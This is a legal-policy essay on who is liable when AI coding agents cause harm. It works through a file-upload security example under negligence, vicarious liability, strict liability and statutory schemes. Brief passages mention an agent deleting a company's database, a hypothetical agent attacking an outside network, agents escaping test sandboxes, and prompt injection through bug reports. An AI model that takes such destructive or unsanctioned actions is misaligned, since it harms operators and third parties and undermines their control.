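According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it had gone no further by August 2026. Illinois legislators introduced two bills with a similar structure in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). Both would make developers liable for defective design and poor warnings, and would extend that liability to deployers who materially change a system or intentionally misuse it.

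### The vendors' replies

Vendors can answer that a coding agent is a general-purpose tool, used for games, payroll systems and school projects, and that a level of caution that suits a bank would be intolerable for someone making a game. Product law partly accepts this argument for components. Under the 1998 Restatement, a company that supplies a sound component is not liable for a defective product that someone else builds with it, unless it took a substantial part in the integration. A developer whose model other companies turn into agents could often rely on this rule. The vendor of the finished agent has a weaker case, because it chose to sell a tool for writing and running software, and some precautions, such as warning users before deleting their work, are useful for almost every kind of software.

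They can also say that the customer controls how it uses the agent. Many agents ask for confirmation until the user switches on auto-accept, so a customer who does that has rejected an available safer design. *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses*, which New York's highest court decided in 1999, shows when this argument works. A reversing school bus injured a driver in a depot. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra, but her employer had declined it. The court held that a product without an optional safety device is not defective if the buyer knows the product well and is aware that the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own use.

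An experienced software company that turns off confirmations in an isolated test environment meets all three conditions. A shopkeeper who has never programmed and clicks "accept all" because the agent keeps interrupting fails the first condition and probably the last. The case also shows that a buyer's informed choice can defeat someone else's claim, since the injured driver had no say in whether to buy the alarm. A software company's customers could be in the same position, and would then have to rely on their claim against the company.

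The vendors' remaining reply is that skilled users know agents make mistakes. California accepts a version of this defence in failure-to-warn claims. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), its Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained air-conditioning technicians about a danger that people in their trade should already know about. By analogy, a vendor might not have to warn professional programmers that generated code needs review. The defence would be much weaker for a vendor that markets its agent to people who cannot program, and weaker still if the vendor knew of a particular flaw that even experts would not expect.

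US Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson seems to see merit on both sides. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that in September 2026 he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unexpected. If the user isn't responsible, either the vendor pays or the victim bears the loss.

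### What Anthropic has told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and supplies models to other vendors, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company anticipates claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law, over harm from model outputs, from autonomous agents or from the way customers use them. The company says that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much liability it bears.

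An earlier version of the prospectus dealt with agents in more detail. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), it warned of claims from customers and users over the actions of rogue agents. Reuters also reports that the company designs its agents to have deep access to customers' systems and to run autonomously for days. The Free Press Journal, relaying Reuters, adds that an agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, and that the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". It was also unsettled when an agent's action could legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. The October filing, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently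 and at scale without human intervention."

A plaintiff could quote these statements to show that Anthropic foresaw harm of this general kind, and foreseeability is part of both negligence and the test for a defective design. A vendor that has told investors its agents may delete customers' data would be in an awkward position if it argued to a jury that nobody could have expected such a loss. The statements do not admit liability, however. Lawyers write risk factors broadly because investors can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers consider possible than of what courts will decide.

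According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms of service, Anthropic's consumer terms make users fully responsible for what its agent does on their behalf. But Anthropic (2026) argued in a policy framework published in June that federal AI rules should not displace ordinary claims under state law, and that complying with those rules should not in itself protect a developer from liability. If Congress followed that advice, state courts would still have to decide whether a coding agent is a product and how safe its design must be.

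## The case for treating the agent's acts as its operator's own

Under the rules discussed so far, someone who sues a deployer or vendor usually has to identify something the company should have done differently, such as reading the code or choosing a safer design. Some scholars would have courts examine what the agent did instead. If the agent's conduct fell below the standard of care, the operator would have to pay, however carefully it had chosen and supervised the agent.

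This matters most when the operator was careful. Suppose the company in the file-upload example runs the $20 test and has an engineer review the change, and both show that customers cannot download each other's files. But the agent has also added previews, which let customers view a document without downloading it, and left the authorisation check out of the preview code. Neither the engineer's review nor the test detects this, and the thief copies the identity documents from the previews. Leaving aside the economic loss rule, a jury could well decide that the company took reasonable care and owes the customers nothing. If an employee had carelessly written the same code, the company would have to pay.

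### Employers and employees

Under the rule of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it recruited, trained and supervised them properly (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, 2024). The rule does not cover independent contractors. Whether someone is an employee or a contractor depends on the extent of the employer's right to control how they work, whatever their contract calls them.

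If a delivery driver hits a cyclist after stopping for coffee on his route, his employer still pays, because the stop was only a minor detour. The employer does not pay if the driver had taken the van to another city for the weekend, which lawyers call a frolic.

Employees seldom have enough money to compensate the people they injure. Employers usually do, and they profit from the work and can monitor the people who do it. Much of this applies to a company that runs a coding agent. Several legal scholars therefore think vicarious liability is the best way to make people train and guide their agents well. Others would confine it to agents that work autonomously in critical settings or are likely to hurt outsiders if they fail. That narrower rule would probably cover an agent that can change live customer records but not one that drafts code in an isolated test environment.

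### Why the rule does not reach software

When Weil and colleagues wrote in November 2024, no court had held anyone vicariously liable for an AI agent. Plaintiffs have since begun to make similar arguments. The group that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

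The main obstacle is that an employer is liable only if its employee committed a tort, and software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The legal scholar Anat Lior, as summarised by Weil and colleagues, argues that this described the programs of the time, which were not comparable to advanced agents, so it should not stop courts from recognising an agency relationship now.

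Courts might be able to treat an agent's acts as its operator's own without making AI a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of an AI system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct, and argue that rules on the second can achieve the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood. *Operational Agency* describes a precedent in Roman law, which made masters liable for the commercial dealings of their slaves even though slaves were not legal persons. A master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it. If the slave had been managing a fund that the master had entrusted to him, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. A court or legislature could similarly make an operator's liability depend on how much authority the operator had given the agent.

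Courts that accepted the comparison with employees would still have to decide who the employer was, because one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third run it. Weil and colleagues suggest that courts may at first treat the developer as the principal, especially if the user is unsophisticated, and later shift liability to users as they gain experience. Respondeat superior also requires that the employer have the right to control how the work is done, and it rests on the assumption that the employer can do so in practice. The less an operator can control its agent, the weaker the comparison, even though uncontrolled agents are a large part of the reason for wanting the rule.

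The limit on scope raises a similar problem, because the rule may not protect victims of the most alarming kind of misconduct. A missing authorisation check would fall within the scope of the agent's work. The deletion of PocketOS's database probably would too, because the agent was trying to complete its task, though by a method its operator would have rejected. But if an agent abandoned its task and attacked a stranger's network in pursuit of a goal nobody had given it, Weil and colleagues think the operator would probably escape vicarious liability.

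### Mobley v. Workday

One American case at first seems to overcome some of these difficulties. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was a software vendor, not an employer.

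In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to continue. The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company is such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent merely because an employer used one to filter out older applicants, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

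She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She ruled only that his other allegations, if true, could support a claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' recent amendments to the lawsuit, over Workday's objection. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

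The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, which Mobley could sue, not Workday's software. The ruling also exposes the vendor to liability, whereas respondeat superior would make the deployer liable for the agent's acts. Most importantly, Judge Lin relied on the statutory phrase "any agent", and negligence law has no statute containing that phrase.

Her reasoning may still influence other courts. She described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them that it does so. If the vendor were not the employers' agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A court could see a similar gap when a company takes care but its coding agent writes code that would be careless if a person had written it. A coding agent also resembles Workday's screening tools more than a spreadsheet, because it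 decides how the software will work. But the court in *Mobley* could fill the gap with wording that Congress had enacted, and a court deciding a negligence claim would have no such wording. California's AB 316 does not provide it, because it removes a defence without making anyone liable for an agent's acts.

### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

A court that attributed an agent's acts to its operator would still need a way to decide whether those acts were wrongful. This problem will become more common. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

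Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts can judge such conduct without asking what the AI system was thinking. Current systems do not have intentions as people do, so a rule that required proof of intent could give immunity to anyone who used one. The law already has two ways to avoid this. It can ascribe an intention, which here would mean presuming that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intention and apply an objective standard such as reasonable care. (Whether a court can treat the operator as having known of or intended the agent's act is a separate question.)

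The law sometimes excuses people for what they did not know or intend, partly to avoid discouraging legitimate conduct. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of public debate. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this leniency to an AI system, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. They also argue that using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

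This last principle seems to support making the company pay in the preview case, because it would have had to pay for an employee's mistake. But Ayres and Balkin mostly want to hold the people behind the AI system to reasonable care. When they discuss a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such statements, and reject a comparison with a careless journalist. A court taking this approach to the preview code would ask what the company and the vendor had done to prevent the mistake. That would largely return the case to ordinary negligence and design defects, and a company that had tested and read the change might not be liable.

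### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes judging the computer's act itself. His main example is the self-driving car, but he means the proposal to cover any computer that receives a task and works out how to complete it, which describes a coding agent well. Abbott believes that suppliers are currently strictly liable for harm that such computers cause, while people who cause the same harm are liable only for negligence. He argues that once computers are safer than people, this difference discourages replacing people with computers, even though doing so would prevent accidents.

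Abbott would therefore relax the rule for a supplier that can prove its computer is safer than a reasonable person. The supplier would be liable only if the computer's act was negligent. A court would decide this by comparing the act with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of how well the supplier had designed the computer. Abbott thinks accident victims are entitled to careful conduct from whatever is driving. His account of current law is doubtful for coding agents, since most design claims already depend on reasonableness, but a court could use his comparison without accepting that account.

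At a later stage, Abbott would compare people with computers. He imagines a driver travelling at forty miles an hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet under automated control, a driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no human could have done better. The rule would not apply if automation was unavailable or too expensive, or if there was another overriding reason not to use it. A company that insisted on writing its login code by hand could eventually be liable for a flaw that an affordable agent would have avoided. By then, courts would also compare computers with one another.

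Abbott would make the supplier pay, not the operator. He considers treating a computer's owner like an employer, but calls this "not an ideal solution" because the owner is often the most likely victim and the manufacturer can do most to improve safety. The owner is the victim when an agent wipes its deployer's database, but in the file-upload example the company's customers suffer much of the loss. The manufacturer's ability to improve safety is a stronger reason, although a deployer that had to pay could still demand a safer agent or try to recover the money from the vendor.

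### The file-upload example under different comparisons

In the preview case, a competent programmer would have known that every way of opening a customer's file needs an authorisation check. A court that compared the agent with a reasonable human programmer would therefore find the omission careless, and the company would have to pay damages even though it had tested and read the change.

Comparing the agent with other agents is more complicated, because the result depends on whether the court compares acts or error rates. Suppose an expert gives comparable agents the same task 100 times, and 98 of the results include the check. If the court compares this agent's act with what the others normally do, the agent fell short. If it compares error rates, an agent that omits the check 2% of the time is no worse than its rivals, and the company pays nothing. Abbott's emphasis on the act favours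 the first approach, as does the way courts treat people. A driver who runs a red light cannot defend himself by proving that he stops at 98% of them.

The table also includes a second, subtler flaw that appears only when two outside packages run together. Competent programmers usually miss it, but most current agents avoid it. In both cases the company took every reasonable precaution.

| What the court compares | Missing check in the preview code | Subtle flaw between two packages |
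|---|---|---|
| The agent's act with a reasonable human programmer's | Company pays | Company does not pay |
| The agent's act with what comparable agents normally do | Company pays | Company pays |
| The agent's error rate with that of comparable agents | Company does not pay if the rate is no worse | Company does not pay if the rate is no worse |
| The company's own conduct with reasonable care | Company does not pay | Company does not pay |

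A standard that compares an agent's acts with those of other agents will become stricter as agents improve, particularly if the court chooses the safest available agent as its benchmark. Abbott mentions the customary, average and safest technology as possible benchmarks without choosing between them. The comparison also requires good records, because the vendor may have retired the model by the time of a trial, and nobody will then be able to repeat the task with it. Human programmers are an easier benchmark for a jury to understand, and expert witnesses can read the code.

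The economic loss rule still applies under each of these comparisons. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's tort, so if the employee would not be liable for a purely financial loss, the employer would not be either.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A stronger version of the position would not require proof that the agent's conduct was careless. People who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals must compensate those they injure even if they took every precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

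Weil thinks that negligence law is too narrow. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would likewise ask whether an AI company ran the standard safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so the standard tests may be inadequate, and a company that ran them all could still cause harm and owe nothing. Weil would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company was risking a catastrophe too large for it or its insurers to pay for. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave in February, describes a framework that combines both ideas with insurance requirements that rise with a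 model's dangerous capabilities.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Restatement (Second) instead listed six factors, including whether the activity suits its location and whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

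Routine coding does not meet these conditions, so the 40,000 customers could not rely on this doctrine. Weil and colleagues considered AI agents clearly uncommon in 2024, but *Operational Agency* reports that by 2026 commercial developer tools routinely let users start a whole team of agents with one instruction. Ordinary precautions also catch many flaws, and those that remain usually cause a loss of data or money, not physical harm. An agent that writes control software for a hospital ventilator could injure someone, but careful testing should greatly reduce that risk.

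Testing offensive cyber capability is a more plausible candidate. To learn how dangerous a model is, its developer may tell an agent to find and exploit vulnerabilities in practice systems. The developer is then the operator, and few organisations do this with the most capable models. An agent that escaped the practice systems could also cause physical harm by disabling a hospital or a power grid.

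The difficult condition to meet is that the risk must remain highly significant despite reasonable care. If an isolated environment without internet access reliably contains the agent, care removes most of the danger, and a developer that failed to isolate its agent was probably just negligent. If agents escape even from well-designed environments, the case for strict liability is much stronger. Claimants would therefore have to be careful about arguing both negligence and strict liability, because stronger evidence that a simple precaution would have worked makes the danger look less abnormal.

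The requirement of physical harm would also defeat many claims. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, so a software company whose files the agent merely copied could not rely on the danger to hospital patients. The older Restatement would raise a further problem, because a court could give a lot of weight to the benefit of testing, which helps developers discover dangers before they release a model.

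Weil and colleagues concede that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would substantially change the law, and that most courts are unlikely to do so without some major event. A legislature could make the change more easily, and could decide whether to include financial loss and whether to apply different rules to different kinds of AI. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue, in an abstract published by Robinette, that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. Under that approach, strict liability could apply to offensive testing and ordinary negligence to website code.

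### The careful operator's incentives

Strict liability gives an operator a reason to be careful, despite the common objection that a careful operator gains nothing from its care. In the earlier figures for sensitive changes, each unreviewed change has a 0.2% chance of leading to a $4 million theft, an expected loss of $8,000. Reading the change costs $200 and prevents half of the thefts, which reduces the expected loss to $4,000. Under negligence, we assume that courts can tell which thefts a careful reading would have prevented and make a company that skipped the reading pay only for those.

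| Rule and choice | Cost of reading | Company's expected payments | Company's total cost | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no reading | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Negligence, reading | $200 | $0 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability, no reading | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, reading | $200 | $4,000 | $4,200 | $0 |

Reading the change saves the company $3,800 under either rule. A company that would have to pay for harm still has a financial reason to prevent it. Lawfare argues more generally that the prospect of judgments and costly settlements can push companies towards safer practices. A careful operator may also pay less for insurance and is less likely to face punitive damages.

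The two rules differ more in what they encourage companies to build. If the upload feature would earn the company $3,000 before these costs, the company would gain from building it under negligence, even though victims would bear an expected loss of $4,000. Under strict liability, the company would abandon it. Supporters prefer that result because the feature would do more harm than good. Weil argues that liability slows AI development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to be cautious. Crootof, writing in Jotwell, takes the worry about innovation seriously but points out that the public bears the harm if AI companies do not pay for it and no other remedy exists.

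This reply depends on the company receiving most of the benefit. A free security tool might save its users millions and earn its developer nothing, and full liability for every mistake could make the developer withdraw it. Strict liability could then suppress tools that do more good than harm.

Strict liability could also discourage companies from replacing people with safer agents, as Abbott fears. Suppose human programmers leave flaws that cause $8,000 of expected loss per change, but only a quarter of this comes from mistakes that a court would call careless, so their employer expects to pay $2,000. An agent that makes half as many mistakes causes $4,000 of expected loss, but under strict liability its operator pays all of it. The company would save $2,000 in liability by choosing the programmers, although they would cause twice as much harm. If the court judged the agent's acts as it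 judges a programmer's, and the same quarter were careless, the operator would pay $1,000 and would have a reason to switch. Comparing the agent with a reasonable human programmer therefore discourages useful tools much less, while still compensating the customers in the preview case.

Neither rule works well if the operator cannot pay for the harm. A company with assets of $100,000 can lose no more than that, however large the theft. If reading a change costs $200 and lowers the chance of a theft by one in a thousand, it reduces the company's expected liability by only $100, so the company has no financial reason to do it. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers checked how their customers reviewed agents' work and charged careless customers more.

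## The case for a standard of care written into statute

Under negligence, product liability and strict liability, a court makes the important decisions after the theft. The company in the file-upload example might release its feature in 2026, face a claim in 2027, and learn from a jury in 2029 whether its programmer should have read the change, which its engineers needed to know in 2026. Supporters of a statutory standard want the legislature to say in advance what secure development requires and to protect companies that comply.

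### Why verdicts give engineers little guidance

Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, has made this case in the most detail. In an interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he points out that juries give no reasons. A typical verdict form records whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant must pay. An engineer who reads that a product was unreasonably dangerous still doesn't know whether the company should have read the agent's change, run another test or chosen a different agent. Another jury might also reach the opposite verdict on the same facts.

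Other industries have more definite rules. Dempsey mentions a lawnmower safety rule that requires a control to stop the blade within three seconds. A designer can build to that rule, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. Courts spent decades deciding case by case what a safe car was before the federal government adopted safety standards for cars, and Dempsey does not think software can wait that long. He also expects clear rules to move money from lawyers to engineers.

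A statute could help victims too. In most American states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident, so the claimant does not have to persuade a jury that the precaution was worth its cost. A legislature can also set aside the economic loss rule and software companies' standard liability disclaimers. Courts have mostly declined to do so.

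### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2019 to plan the country's response to cyber threats. Its final report, in March 2020, recommended making "final goods assemblers" liable for damage from attacks on known vulnerabilities they had not patched. According to Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020), the final goods assembler is the one legal entity attached to a finished product that enters a licence agreement with its user. A user would therefore know whom to sue, even if the product contained code from dozens of suppliers. Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the commission, compared the assembler to a carmaker, which may put off fixing a broken visor but must answer for faulty brakes.

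The commission also drafted a bill. As Musser describes it, a vendor would satisfy its duty if and only if it released a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Claimants could recover for physical injury and property damage, and for economic losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the vendor's annual revenue.

This is about as clear as a legal standard can be, since an engineer can apply it by counting days. But a vendor that carelessly released a dangerous product would owe nothing for attacks during the first 90 days after it learned of the vulnerability, and the 90 days might never begin for a vendor that avoided looking for vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Software Liability Is Just a Starting Point* adds that liability for unpatched flaws would not change much without clear security standards for the whole supply chain and incentives for users to install the patches.

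The cap is less clear than the deadline. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, asks whether it limits what each claimant can recover or what the vendor must pay in total. If it applies to each claimant, a vendor whose software runs at 425 of the Fortune 500 companies could owe more than 63 times its annual revenue. If it applies to the total, victims have a reason to sue before the others do. If the company in the file-upload example had revenue of $10 million and the $75,000 threshold were ignored, the cap would be $1.5 million and the losses $4 million, or $100 for each of 40,000 records. If courts paid claims in order, the first 15,000 would use up the money. Musser suggests letting the defendant convert the lawsuits into a single class action that shares a limited fund among all the victims. In this example, the fund would pay $37.50 a record.

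Members of Congress offered several of the commission's recommendations as amendments to that year's defence bill, but not the one on liability. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that six years after Congress set up the commission, the government had carried out almost all of its proposals, with liability the glaring exception.

### The 2023 strategy and federal attestation

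The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for legislation to make software companies liable for insecure products. The legislation would have spared open-source developers, and scholars usually take the same view. DFRLab surveyed 123 articles on software liability and, as Musser notes, found none that favoured holding such developers liable. Under that approach, if a coding agent installs a flawed open-source package, the business that ships the finished product would be liable for the flaw.

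The strategy also promised "an adaptable safe harbor framework" for companies that develop and maintain their software securely (quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*). A safe harbour legally protects a defendant who followed specified practices. The administration meant to base this one partly on the Secure Software Development Framework, voluntary guidelines from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* predicted that such a law would create de facto security standards for courts to enforce. But the administration published no bill, and Techdirt objected that regulating how people write code would be a serious matter.

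Federal purchasing rules went further. Under an executive order of May 2021, companies that sold software to the government had to attest that they followed secure development practices drawn from NIST's guidance. A false attestation could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government. In July 2025, for example, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations under the Act that it had sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities. Private customers cannot use the Act to recover their own losses.

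The Trump administration has since retreated from attestation. In June 2025 it revoked much of a last-minute Biden order that would have tightened the rules for contractors, complaining that those rules "prioritized compliance checklists over genuine security investments". In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed. Agencies can still ask for an attestation, and suppliers that lie in one can still be penalized.

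The government has continued to produce voluntary guidance. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Forkast expects it to influence negligence cases in the same way as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which plaintiffs' lawyers already routinely cite as the benchmark for accepted practice. Such guidance is only evidence of reasonable care, so it gives engineers less certainty than a statute would.

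### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Dempsey's proposal for a federal law has three parts. The lowest, the floor, is a list of flaws that software must not contain. MITRE, a research organisation that works mainly for the federal government, keeps a catalogue of weaknesses, which are general types of coding mistake. It had 934 entries when Dempsey spoke in January 2024. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. There are hundreds of thousands of known vulnerabilities, with about 25,000 more each year, but they result from the same few types of mistake. Dempsey estimates that nearly half of the weaknesses on MITRE's annual list of the worst have appeared on every list since 2019.

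His examples include default passwords and path traversal, in which an attacker alters a file's address to reach restricted parts of the system. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would choose the forbidden weaknesses after public consultation. If an attacker exploited one of them, the developer would be liable almost automatically.

No list can include every dangerous flaw, so above the floor Dempsey would use the test for a defective design, which depends on whether a reasonable alternative was available. But a developer that followed sound practices would have a safe harbour for flaws that were hard to find. Those practices might include recording where every component came from, using tools to check the code for known errors, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) summarises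 the scheme as dividing flaws into easy ones that vendors should have fixed, hard ones that nobody could reasonably expect them to find, and a middle group for courts to decide.

*Standards for Software Liability* bases the floor on the product and the safe harbour on the process. This is useful in the file-upload example. MITRE's catalogue lists missing authorisation, so CISA could include it in the floor. The company would then be liable for the missing check, and could not defend itself with records of how carefully it had worked.

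One objection to any such floor is that a flaw usually considered severe can be harmless in context. An overflow bug in a program that runs on one disconnected laboratory computer may not be worth fixing. Dempsey largely meets this objection by imposing liability only when somebody exploits the flaw and causes damage. A developer that correctly judges the risk to be tiny can leave the flaw alone and will probably never pay for it. The same limit stops people from searching for flaws merely to sue over them, a practice he compares to patent trolling. The R Street Institute's *Software liability* raises the related concern that the facts of a real breach are often so unclear that opportunists could sue careful and careless companies alike. Dempsey's limit does little to address this concern, because in these cases a breach has already caused a loss.

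The proposal also assumes that the software's developer is easy to identify. Dempsey is thinking mainly of one business suing another that sold it a program. When an agent writes a feature for a company's own website, the company is the natural candidate for developer, because it decided to release the code. But unless the bill specified this, the company could argue that the agent's vendor was the developer.

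### State safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act has provided a safe harbour since 2018. A business has a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The business must prove that it qualifies. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, notes that the first three of the six frameworks on the statute's list come from NIST. A business with no programme does not violate the Act, but it faces an ordinary negligence claim without this defence.

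In the file-upload example, an Ohio court would examine what the company's programme required for changes to code. If it required a person to review every change before release, the programmer broke the rule and the company may have lost its defence. If it required only that the company manage the risks of software development, the company has a much better chance of keeping its defence. The law therefore gives businesses some reason to write vague programmes, even though it is meant to improve security.

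Some other states protect defendants less directly. Connecticut, in 2021, and Texas, in 2025, enacted safe harbours against punitive damages only, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Neither law would affect customers seeking compensation for their losses. Tennessee's 2024 law bars class actions over a cybersecurity event unless the defendant was grossly negligent or worse. Since few of the 40,000 customers would hire a lawyer to recover $100, the law would give the defendant something close to immunity from their claims.

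States are also starting to give legal protection to those who follow AI standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana have written voluntary standards into AI laws, but the legal effect of complying with the same framework varies by state. AI liability bills elsewhere include safe harbours copied from the Texas AI law. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce that law, so its safe harbour does not affect private negligence claims.

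### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most complete statutory standard so far. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, together with any remote processing they need to work. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, design the product accordingly, and sell it with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. After the sale, the manufacturer must deal with new vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

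Under the timetable in the 2024 text, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the main duties will apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and regulators can order recalls.

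A coding agent that programmers install on their computers is probably a product with digital elements, so its vendor must secure it against attacks such as hidden instructions in bug reports. A business that sells a program under its own name is that program's manufacturer, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The agent's vendor is therefore not the manufacturer of everything its customers build with the agent.

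The Act does not give victims a right to compensation. When the European Commission published its proposal in 2022, the consumer organisation BEUC asked for better redress (Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act European Commission unveils proposal to increase cybersecurity*). The final text partly meets that request by adding the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. A breach could also help an individual claimant indirectly. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a breach can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, although that directive would probably not cover the theft of documents. In Germany, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate them, so German courts may have to decide whether the Act is such a law. The reports that the Act requires could also help a claimant, because they show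 when the manufacturer knew about the flaw, although the Act provides that reporting alone does not increase liability.

The UK has only a voluntary code for software makers, who assess their own compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity* describes a parliamentary committee's call to make developers liable for avoidable vulnerabilities. British companies that sell products in the EU must follow the Cyber Resilience Act anyway, and an English court could treat its requirements as evidence of what a careful developer does.

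### The file-upload example under each scheme

| Scheme | Does it cover the upload feature? | Who answers? | Standard | Protection for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarium draft | Probably, as an application | The company, as final goods assembler | Release a patch within 90 days of learning of the flaw | Complete, because the company did not know of the flaw |
| 2023 Strategy | Unclear, since no bill followed | Companies that make software | Reasonable precautions, for Congress to define | Safe harbour for secure development |
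| Dempsey's proposal | Yes, if the law treats the website as software the company developed | The company | No listed weakness; above that, no unreasonable design | None, if missing authorisation is on the list |
| Ohio's Act | Yes | The company, as holder of the data | Ordinary negligence | Full defence if it followed a suitable written programme |
| Federal attestation | Only if the company sells the software to an agency that requires it | The company, to the government | A truthful attestation | None against customers |
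| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the feature supports a product, such as a phone app | The company, to regulators | Risk-based security, including access control | None written into the Act for civil claims |

The 40,000 customers would do best under Dempsey's proposal. The Solarium draft would fail them for a second reason, which is that their individual losses are far below $75,000. Perhaps the most surprising gap is in the Cyber Resilience Act, whose recitals exclude websites that do not support the working of a product. The same missing check could violate the Act if customers also uploaded documents through the company's app, but fall outside it if they used only a browser.

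### Paperwork that an agent can write

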